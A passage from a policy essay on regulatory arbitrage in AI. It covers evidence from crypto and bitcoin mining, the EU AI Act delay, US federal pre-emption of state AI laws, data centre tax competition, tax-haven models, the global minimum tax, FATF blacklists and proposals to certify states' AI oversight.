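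Crypto trading should be even easier to move than bank lending, because a trader can switch exchanges in minutes. In *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), Brian Feinstein and Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School describe how they tested whether regulation moves trading, using dozens of major regulatory actions in China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They looked for unusual changes in bitcoin and ether trading around each action, both worldwide and on exchanges in the country concerned. They found essentially no sign that regulation drove trading away or attracted it, across hundreds of versions of the analysis. They argue that if even crypto traders don't leave, governments should worry less about businesses that are harder to move.

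This evidence is useful but weaker than it sounds. For 23 American actions, the range of plausible effects on bitcoin trading mostly extended far above and below zero, so the analysis could have missed quite large movements. In *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), Feinstein and Werbach acknowledge that null results support only limited conclusions and that outright bans do affect trading. They add that American securities rules influenced how projects sold new tokens.

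*Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News* (2020) found instead that prices, transaction volumes and numbers of users all responded substantially to news about regulation. News of general bans or of treating tokens as securities did the most damage, while news of legal frameworks designed for crypto coincided with strong gains. The two studies may partly be measuring different things, since a ban can lower the price of bitcoin everywhere without moving trade from one country to another. But they also disagree about volumes, and neither is conclusive.

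China's ban on bitcoin mining is a clearer case. Miners run large numbers of specialised computers to earn new coins, so their operations resemble data centres more than trading firms. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of world mining fell from about a third in June 2021 to zero in July, after the government cracked down. By the end of August the American share had reached about 35%, roughly double its level in April. China's share was back above 20% in September, probably because some miners had never left and had at first hidden their location.

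| Activity | Did it move towards lighter rules? |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing as a whole | No significant effect |
| The dirtiest manufacturing | Somewhat |
| Bank lending and new branches | Yes, mainly to countries with strong legal protection |
| Crypto trading, after ordinary rules | Disputed |
| Bitcoin mining, after a ban | Yes, much of it within months |

An ordinary licensing or disclosure rule therefore seems unlikely to drive many AI firms abroad, while a ban or an expensive capital rule might. The human traders in Feinstein and Werbach's study may also have stayed out of habit, or because they didn't think a new rule would affect them. An agent that compares jurisdictions every day and can open an account elsewhere by itself would have less reason to stay, so the crypto results are a poor guide to how AI-run companies would behave.

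### Europe's delay

Governments may relax their rules even if few firms threaten to leave, because many want a national champion, a firm they support or shield so that their country can lead in an industry. Mistral, a French developer of AI models, is Europe's main candidate. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral and a German developer, Aleph Alpha, had lobbied for lighter treatment. The final Act kept binding rules but exempted many open models from part of them. A few weeks after governments approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed some politicians who had defended Mistral as an alternative to American companies.

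In July 2025, more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause its AI Act for two years. They got part of what they wanted in mid-2026, when the EU adopted an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

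Besides lobbying, late technical standards also contributed to the delay. The Act lets companies show that they comply by following official standards, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what the Act required, so even a government with no interest in champions might have chosen to wait.

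Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU presented the changes as a boost to competitiveness but mainly bought itself time. If she is right, the delay is a mild form of lowering standards, since the same duties will apply in 2027 and 2028 unless companies win another postponement. The EU also left its rules for general-purpose models in force and added new prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The delay helps an American or Chinese seller of recruitment software as much as a European one, so it is a clumsy way to support a European champion.

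### Washington against the states

In the United States, the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI strictly. Federal law can override state law, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump tried to achieve something similar to the ban by executive order.

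The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) pressures states over their AI laws. It creates a Justice Department task force solely to challenge these laws in court. It makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money and lets agencies attach similar conditions to other grants. It also asks two regulators to consider whether existing federal powers override state laws.

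The order gives two main reasons. The first is that companies, especially start-ups, find it hard to follow 50 different sets of rules. Lancieri and colleagues also worry about this effect of fragmentation, and a single national standard would reduce it whether the standard was strict or lax. The second is that the United States is in a race with adversaries and has to let its companies innovate freely. Only the second reason supports the "minimally burdensome" standard that the order calls for.

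After almost a year, the administration has no statute or court ruling that overrides state AI laws, but Colorado has changed its law anyway. The original, passed in 2024, was the first broad state law on high-risk AI, and Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure can't be the only reason for the change, because Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original and legislators had already postponed it in 2025.

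Congress may still limit state regulation of AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

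On 19 November Trahan proposed a different kind of override, a "floor" that would replace state laws weaker than the federal standard and leave stronger ones in place. The original bill works more like a ceiling in the areas it covers, because it prevents states from going further. A floor would stop a race to the bottom between American states, since none could attract firms with rules weaker than the federal minimum. A ceiling also stops the race, but it prevents California from passing stricter laws that lead other states to strengthen theirs.

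Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to persist but thinks a federal standard is possible after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. A federal floor may have better prospects in that Congress, although Trump could veto it. A floor would also require deciding which state laws are stronger, which could be difficult when one requires more audits and another requires faster reports.

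### Competing for data centres

Governments also compete through tax breaks. Many American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, which is valuable because owners may replace the chips every few years. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the exemption saved companies $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to the state legislature's auditors. In 2019 the auditors estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. Owners can't move a completed data centre, but they can choose among many suitable sites before building it, so taxes have a large effect on the choice.

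The Gulf states offer government capital, cheap electricity and land. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, about 60 times as much as the 84-megawatt site described earlier. OpenAI agreed to take part in the first gigawatt. That same month, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up its own AI company, Humain. Both countries depend on American permission for their chips. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each country's leading AI company, provided the companies met security and reporting requirements. A firm could therefore use the Gulf to avoid European rules or high electricity prices, but it could not easily avoid American law.

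These offers have become more attractive as Americans have turned against data centres. In November 2026, voters in several states approved measures to limit construction, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries will*, report that technology companies are promising to accept fewer taxpayer subsidies and pay more to the places that host them. Barnes (2026) suggests in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* that these companies may look to Latin America for friendlier governments.

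President Trump has threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, which would make leaving expensive. According to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026), he announced the tax on 20 November without giving a rate or starting date, and before telling his own officials. He said his administration would not allow a proposed data centre in Finland. Google had committed €13 billion to AI infrastructure in Finland in September, and Amazon had announced plans to invest €18 billion in Germany, partly in data centres.

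In the earlier formula, a tax like this raises M, the cost of moving. Suppose a $1 billion data centre would last 20 years and cost $30 million a year less to run in Finland than in Texas. Ignoring interest, building in Finland would save the company $600 million, so the tax would have to exceed 60% of the construction cost to make Texas the cheaper choice. A smaller tax would deter only companies that were almost indifferent between the two sites.

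A company might also avoid the tax by renting space in a Finnish operator's data centre instead of building its own. Foreign companies would presumably not pay the tax, which would help them compete for customers who want local data centres.

The threat has little to do with regulatory arbitrage in the usual sense, because the EU regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. Trump justified it by saying that China would otherwise take all the data centres. Whatever its purpose, a tax on leaving would lower l for the United States and g for its rivals in the two-state game, because fewer firms would leave. A future American government could then regulate more strictly without losing as many data centres. It could also neglect the companies and towns involved, because the companies would find it harder to go elsewhere.

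### Shielding firms from foreign enforcement

Colorado's new law and Europe's delay both lowered standards at home. A government can also keep strict rules at home and protect its firms from enforcement abroad, as Britain did with its 1980 law against complying with foreign orders. If a state stops requiring safety tests for agents, its own residents are among the first to suffer, but if it keeps the tests for agents sold at home and helps its firms ignore French fines, most of the harm falls on the French. A government can therefore protect its firms from foreign enforcement without angering many of its own voters, even when d is so large that it would never relax the rule itself.

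In the moving formula, lower standards increase S, the amount a firm saves by being in that state, while shielding reduces p, the chance that another state can punish the firm.

The United States has recently put more pressure on foreign governments that regulate its technology companies. In September 2025, President Trump threatened trade measures on the same day that the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case. In December, his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. Neither action removed any EU law, and the Commission still asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in 2026. But regulators who expect tariffs or travel bans may hesitate to impose large fines, and outsiders would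 have trouble detecting this.

A government can also shield firms by enforcing a shared rule slowly. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office usually leads any case against it. For Google, Meta and many others that country is Ireland, which collects a great deal of tax from them. The Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023, the largest GDPR penalty at the time, so Lancieri and colleagues go too far when they say that technology companies captured the regulator and so prevented enforcement. But the regulator had not wanted to impose a fine, and did so only because a board of European regulators overruled it.

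The AI Act avoids part of this problem by giving the Commission, instead of any one country, the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Ireland can't delay a case against OpenAI as it could under the GDPR. The United States can still delay one by threatening tariffs, and no board of regulators can overrule it.

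## Agreements that penalise states outside them

States could stop competing for AI firms by agreeing on common limits. But some states will stay outside any agreement, and firms that dislike the limits can move there. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) showed that staying outside an agreement becomes more profitable for a tax haven as others join, because the remaining havens have fewer competitors.

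Registries for AI-run companies could compete in the same way as tax havens. Suppose 100 firms would each save $5 million a year by moving to a haven, and two identical havens compete for them. If one charges $3 million a firm, the other can win all 100 by charging slightly less. Each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until fees are close to the cost of serving a firm. If one haven then signs the agreement and closes, the other can charge almost $5 million a firm, or almost $500 million in total.

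### Closing havens together

Elsayyad and Konrad's full model is less extreme, because some customers have a favourite haven, perhaps for its language or legal system. Suppose 20 of the 100 firms would consider only haven A, 10 would consider only haven B, and the other 70 would choose whichever is cheaper.

A can always earn $100 million by charging its 20 loyal firms the full $5 million each. To earn the same from 90 firms, it would have to charge about $1.1 million each, so it will never charge less. B can therefore charge just under that, serve 80 firms and earn about $89 million. If either haven closes, its loyal firms stay at home and the other haven can charge every other firm $5 million.

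| Havens open | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $100m | $89m |
| Only A | $450m | – |
| Only B | – | $400m |

Suppose the firms' home country offers to pay the havens to close. If it approaches A first, A will accept $100 million. B is then the only haven left and will want $400 million, so the total is $500 million a year. Starting with B raises the total to $539 million. But if the country offers to pay only when both close, neither can hope to become the last haven, and $189 million is enough.

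Closing both havens would bring the country $500 million in tax but cost its firms the $311 million they were saving after fees. Paying $189 million to close both is worthwhile if the government values a dollar of revenue somewhat more than a dollar left with the firms, but paying $500 million never is. Closing only one haven leaves the country worse off than closing neither, because its firms then pay much higher fees to the remaining one.

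The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, did roughly the opposite of what the model implies it should have done. It approached havens separately, and most of the early agreements were with small ones. In 2009, deposits shifted towards havens without treaties, which is the kind of movement that would make holding out profitable.

Paying havens to close might encourage other countries to open one in order to be paid, a drawback the model leaves out because it has a fixed number of havens. Penalties avoid this problem, but they have to cost the last haven more than it earns. Threatening firms with the loss of customers at home also helps. If that risk is worth $3 million a year to each firm, the last haven can charge each no more than $2 million, and its maximum income falls from $500 million to $200 million.

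### A tax that other countries can collect

In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a haven taxes a group's profits at less than 15%, other countries can collect the difference.

The AI company that licensed its model from a haven subsidiary was too small for this tax, so multiply all its figures by ten. The subsidiary now has $320 million of profit and pays the haven 5%, or $16 million. The top-up to 15% is another $32 million, leaving aside an allowance for staff and equipment, of which a paper subsidiary has very little. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* gives the order in which governments may claim the money:

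1. The haven can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If the haven doesn't, the country of the group's parent company can.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

The company saved $64 million a year before the minimum tax and saves $32 million after it. The haven can't restore the full saving by keeping its 5% rate, because the company would then pay the other $32 million to another government, so the haven may as well collect that money itself. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the tax, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. Speck also asks whether havens will now compete in other ways, such as tax incentives. A haven that collected $32 million and gave $20 million back as a subsidy would have undone much of the tax.

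This design largely solves the problem of the last haven. Even if one country stayed out and kept a zero rate, companies there would still pay at least 15%, as long as the countries where their parent companies are based take part.

The United States, the most important of those countries, has since obtained an exemption for its companies. In 2025 the US Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, but dropped it after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt those companies. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that 147 countries and jurisdictions had accepted the arrangement, according to RegFollower. Groups with American headquarters are exempt from the second and third steps for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, but still owe any domestic top-up tax where they operate (EY (2026)). Other countries can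 qualify for the same treatment if their own tax rules are strong enough. A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* named the United States as the only country that had qualified so far.

The United States has a minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits, but the tax averages a group's payments across countries, so high taxes in Germany can offset low ones in a haven. A haven that keeps its 5% rate can therefore attract American groups again, and they were already the heaviest users of havens. It can't easily do this and also collect the windfall from a domestic top-up tax, because that tax would apply to American groups too.

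Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes what other countries got in return, including a renewed commitment that domestic top-up taxes take priority. In *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, a brief for an American campaign group, Milin and Georges consider the result flawed but better than abandoning the tax. They are probably right, since a tax haven still has a good reason to collect the tax from European and Asian corporate groups.

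A similar rule could work for capital reserves. If the agreed minimum for an AI-run company were $5 million and its haven required only $1 million, the states where it had customers could make it deposit the other $4 million with them. A missing safety test would be harder to make up for, because those states would need access to the model to run one.

### Lists of risky countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes two lists of countries with weak controls. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring. FATF asks its members to apply extra checks and countermeasures to countries on the blacklist. In February 2021 the blacklist contained only Iran and North Korea, and the grey list had 19 countries, including Panama, Mauritius and the Cayman Islands.

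Grey-listing doesn't forbid any payments. If it works, it is because foreign banks decide that customers in a listed country are riskier and more expensive to check. Many correspondent banks left Belize because they judged customers there the same way.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates how grey-listing affected capital inflows in 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries often have other troubles that keep investors away, so the study used machine learning to choose which other influences to control for, such as growth, credit ratings and American interest rates. It found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was grey-listed. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank lending and similar flows each fell by roughly 3% of GDP or slightly more.

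*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) found a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points around the dates FATF published its decisions. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, the older estimate means a loss of $760 million and the newer one a loss of $130 million to $260 million. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after FATF removed them from the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

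Even the smaller figure is uncertain. Lagarda and Verastegui mention research whose result depends on which countries are in the sample and what counts as a listing. Kida and Paetzold cite Robert Kudrle's study of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007, which found that listing had little systematic effect on their banking business. That is discouraging, because tax havens are the closest match for a country that registers AI-run companies. Banks also check many other lists and buy detailed reports on individual customers, so they may learn little from a country's grey-listing.

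The lists seem to have changed laws. According to *Globalization, Terrorist Finance, and Global Conflict* (2002), FATF threatened nearly twenty jurisdictions with restrictions on market access around 2000, and most of them passed new money-laundering laws within two years. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made financing terrorism a crime. One reason, according to Morse's *The Bankers' Blacklist*, is that banks in a listed country lobby their government for new laws when foreign banks cut back their lending. Governments may also act because they expect a listing to hurt, whether or not it would.

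Passing a law is easier than enforcing it, and Lagarda and Verastegui point out that their results do not show whether money laundering fell. A state could likewise pass a law on AI-run companies to get off a list and never inspect any of those companies. FATF now tries to assess whether a country's controls work in practice, and whoever keeps a list for AI would have to do the same.

Lists have an advantage over paying havens to close because the last holdout is the easiest to penalise. A bank gives up a lot of business by avoiding 60 countries, but almost none by avoiding a single small country.

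### Trade bans in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It also restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. UNEP's *Article 4*, the text of these rules on the UN environment programme's website, has several parts:

- Members had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993.
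- They had to draw up a list of products that contained the chemicals, and then ban imports of those from non-members too.
- They had to consider a ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics that a factory had cleaned with CFCs.
- They had to discourage exports of the technology for making or using the chemicals, and stop subsidising such exports.
- A non-member that met the limits and reported its data could trade as if it had joined.

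The Montreal Protocol's trade bans hurt non-members more as membership grew. A country that made refrigerators with CFCs could still export them while half the world was outside the treaty, but it had almost nowhere to sell them once nearly everyone had joined, as every UN member state eventually did. The treaty also kept the penalty fair by letting a country that cut its emissions trade freely without signing.

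The bans only partly explain this success. Few companies made CFCs, substitutes became available, and developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to help pay for the change. China and India joined only after members had agreed to create the fund, so the money may have mattered as much to them as the threat to their trade.

### Certifying states instead of firms

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an agreement for AI that combines restrictions on trade with assessments like FATF's. A new International AI Organization would certify that a state supervises its AI companies properly. Air travel already works similarly. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar all the airlines of a country whose oversight falls short.

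The scheme would have five main steps.

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards.
2. Each state writes the standards into its law and supervises its own companies.
3. The organisation checks the law and the state's ability to enforce it, and certifies states that pass.
4. Certified states refuse AI products from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them chips.
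5. A state that doesn't apply these restrictions loses its own certificate.

The last step is optional, but it gives members a reason to enforce the agreement. A member that punishes an outsider usually loses some trade, so each member would prefer to leave the punishment to others. Under this rule, a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk its trade with every other member. Trager and colleagues also cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a large market left the agreement, others might follow until little of it remained.

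They suggest three kinds of licence as standards: one for developing models with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, one for the companies that develop them, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These thresholds date from 2023 and were only examples. By the arithmetic used earlier for larger models, about 380 H100s could do 10²⁴ calculations in 90 days, so a state today would have to license a great many models.

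### Certifying the United States and China

The two countries that matter most would be the hardest to certify, because inspectors may need to know how leading developers train their models to judge whether a state oversees them well, and each government would fear that the information would reach the other. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave inspections of companies to each country's own regulator. They also suggest reserving seats on the organisation's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

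This protects secrets but makes the certificate less informative. A government that wanted to favour its national champion could report no problems, and the organisation would have trouble disproving it.

Refusing a certificate would be harder still. The United States would probably fail now by the standards that Trager and colleagues sketch, because it has no federal licence for developing large models. The other members would then have to stop buying American AI, and they could hardly threaten to withhold chips that are made with American technology. The minimum tax suggests that they would instead accept American rules as equivalent and carry on. China already faces chip controls, so a threat to refuse it chips would add little unless certification offered a way to get those controls lifted, which the United States seems unlikely to agree to.

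An agreement that exempted the United States and China could still be useful against small havens, but it would do nothing about the largest developers. Other governments would also reasonably ask why they should accept inspections that those two countries had avoided.

### What counts as an AI product

Trager and colleagues propose that states refuse goods made with AI from an uncertified state anywhere in the supply chain. It is fairly clear how this rule would apply to an agent that sells its services directly to customers, but much less clear how it would apply to a chair whose designer asked a chatbot for ideas, or a car with software that an agent helped to write.

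The Montreal Protocol had the same difficulty with goods made with CFCs but not containing them. In 1993, its members concluded that banning trade in such goods with non-members wasn't feasible. The problem would be worse for AI because, while a laboratory can find CFCs in a refrigerator, a finished drawing or computer program usually carries no reliable sign of which model produced it.

One alternative is to follow the product from owner to owner, as certifiers do with sustainably harvested wood. That works when each seller keeps records and has something to lose by faking them. But a company in a certified state could download an open-weight AI model from an uncertified state and run it on its own computers, so there would be no foreign seller and no shipment to stop.

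A narrower rule would be much easier to enforce. States could refuse agents and hosted models that uncertified states supply directly, but still accept their ordinary goods. A haven could then still profit from AI by using it to make those goods. For example, a furniture maker there might run its whole business with unlicensed agents and export to certified states as before.

### How small a non-member can be

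Agents need so few chips that a haven for them can be very small. Even in a certified state, a site with 1,000 chips would need no licence under the suggested threshold, and it could run about 12,500 agents on the earlier assumptions. Trager and colleagues designed these licences for the most advanced models, and an agreement about agents would need other standards, such as identity checks by hosting companies.

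The trade restrictions would still reduce what the last haven could earn. Suppose 90 of the original 100 firms sell mainly to certified states and would lose those customers by moving. The haven can then attract only the other ten, and its maximum income falls from $500 million to $50 million. But those ten would probably include the firms that depend least on lawful customers, such as those that make their money from fraud, so the harm might fall by much less than 90%.

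For an island with an economy of $300 million, $50 million would still be a sixth of its income. It might have few exports for other states to boycott. Fifty certified states could outbid the firms by paying a little over $1 million a year each, much less than the harm a large fraud operation could do. They would have to risk encouraging imitators, or pay only states that had joined before a certain date.

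Some small states might stay out because they can't afford a regulator. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could inspect companies on such a state's behalf, while the state imposed any penalties. This would help states that want to comply, but one that profits from lax rules would have no reason to ask for it.

### Where international talks stand

No agreement like this exists for AI, and governments don't appear close to one. Trager and colleagues wanted a world summit to start a process that would settle the structure of the new organisation within six months. Britain hosted a summit in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration about the risks of advanced AI, but the summit didn't create the organisation. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. The next summit, in New Delhi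 in February 2026, ended with another voluntary declaration.

The main binding treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU have signed it. It requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but gives them wide discretion over how to deal with private companies. It has no trade penalties for states that have not joined.

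The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on its governance, with the first two meetings planned in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence and can't make rules. The United States still voted against appointing its 40 members in February 2026. An American official had told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. China has taken the opposite position and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

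United Nations University considers a single global regulator unlikely and suggests that states recognise one another's safety standards instead. To enter a market, developers would have to show records of how they trained and tested a model, and outsiders could audit those records. The system could start in two or three large markets without a treaty. It would help honest firms that now face several sets of tests, but regulators in each market would still need to decide which foreign tests to trust.

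For now, the strongest pressure on other countries comes from measures that governments take alone, such as the American chip rule. A haven can sometimes avoid this pressure by finding another supplier or protector, which would be much harder if the large powers acted together.

### States that did not write the rules

Many governments have had little part in writing AI rules so far. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that seven rich countries belonged to all seven of the international AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, mostly developing ones, belonged to none. The United Nations University warns of a two-tier world in which some countries control the technology and the rest follow rules set by others.

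FATF gives this complaint some support. It has about 40 members but expects some 200 jurisdictions to meet its standards, and Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses from grey-listing fell mainly on emerging and developing economies. The minimum tax also supports it, because small havens have changed their laws to comply while the richest country obtained an exemption for its own companies. RegFollower describes critics who think such concessions are pushing tax reform away from the OECD and towards the UN, where poorer countries have more votes.

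The usual reply is that people harmed by an agent didn't write the rules of its haven either. This is convincing for fraud and hacking, where a state that shelters the agents lets them harm people abroad. It is much weaker for rules on training large models. A country with no leading developer may pose no such danger, yet its hospitals and universities could lose access to chips because it couldn't afford the regulator that certification requires.

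The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar objection by giving poorer countries more time and money, and by judging non-members on what they did. An AI agreement could do the same, and could give states without leading developers real votes on its board, as Trager and colleagues recommend. Giving more states a vote would probably slow agreement on standards. Trager and colleagues would let a small group of states start, but states that joined later would have to accept rules they had no part in writing.
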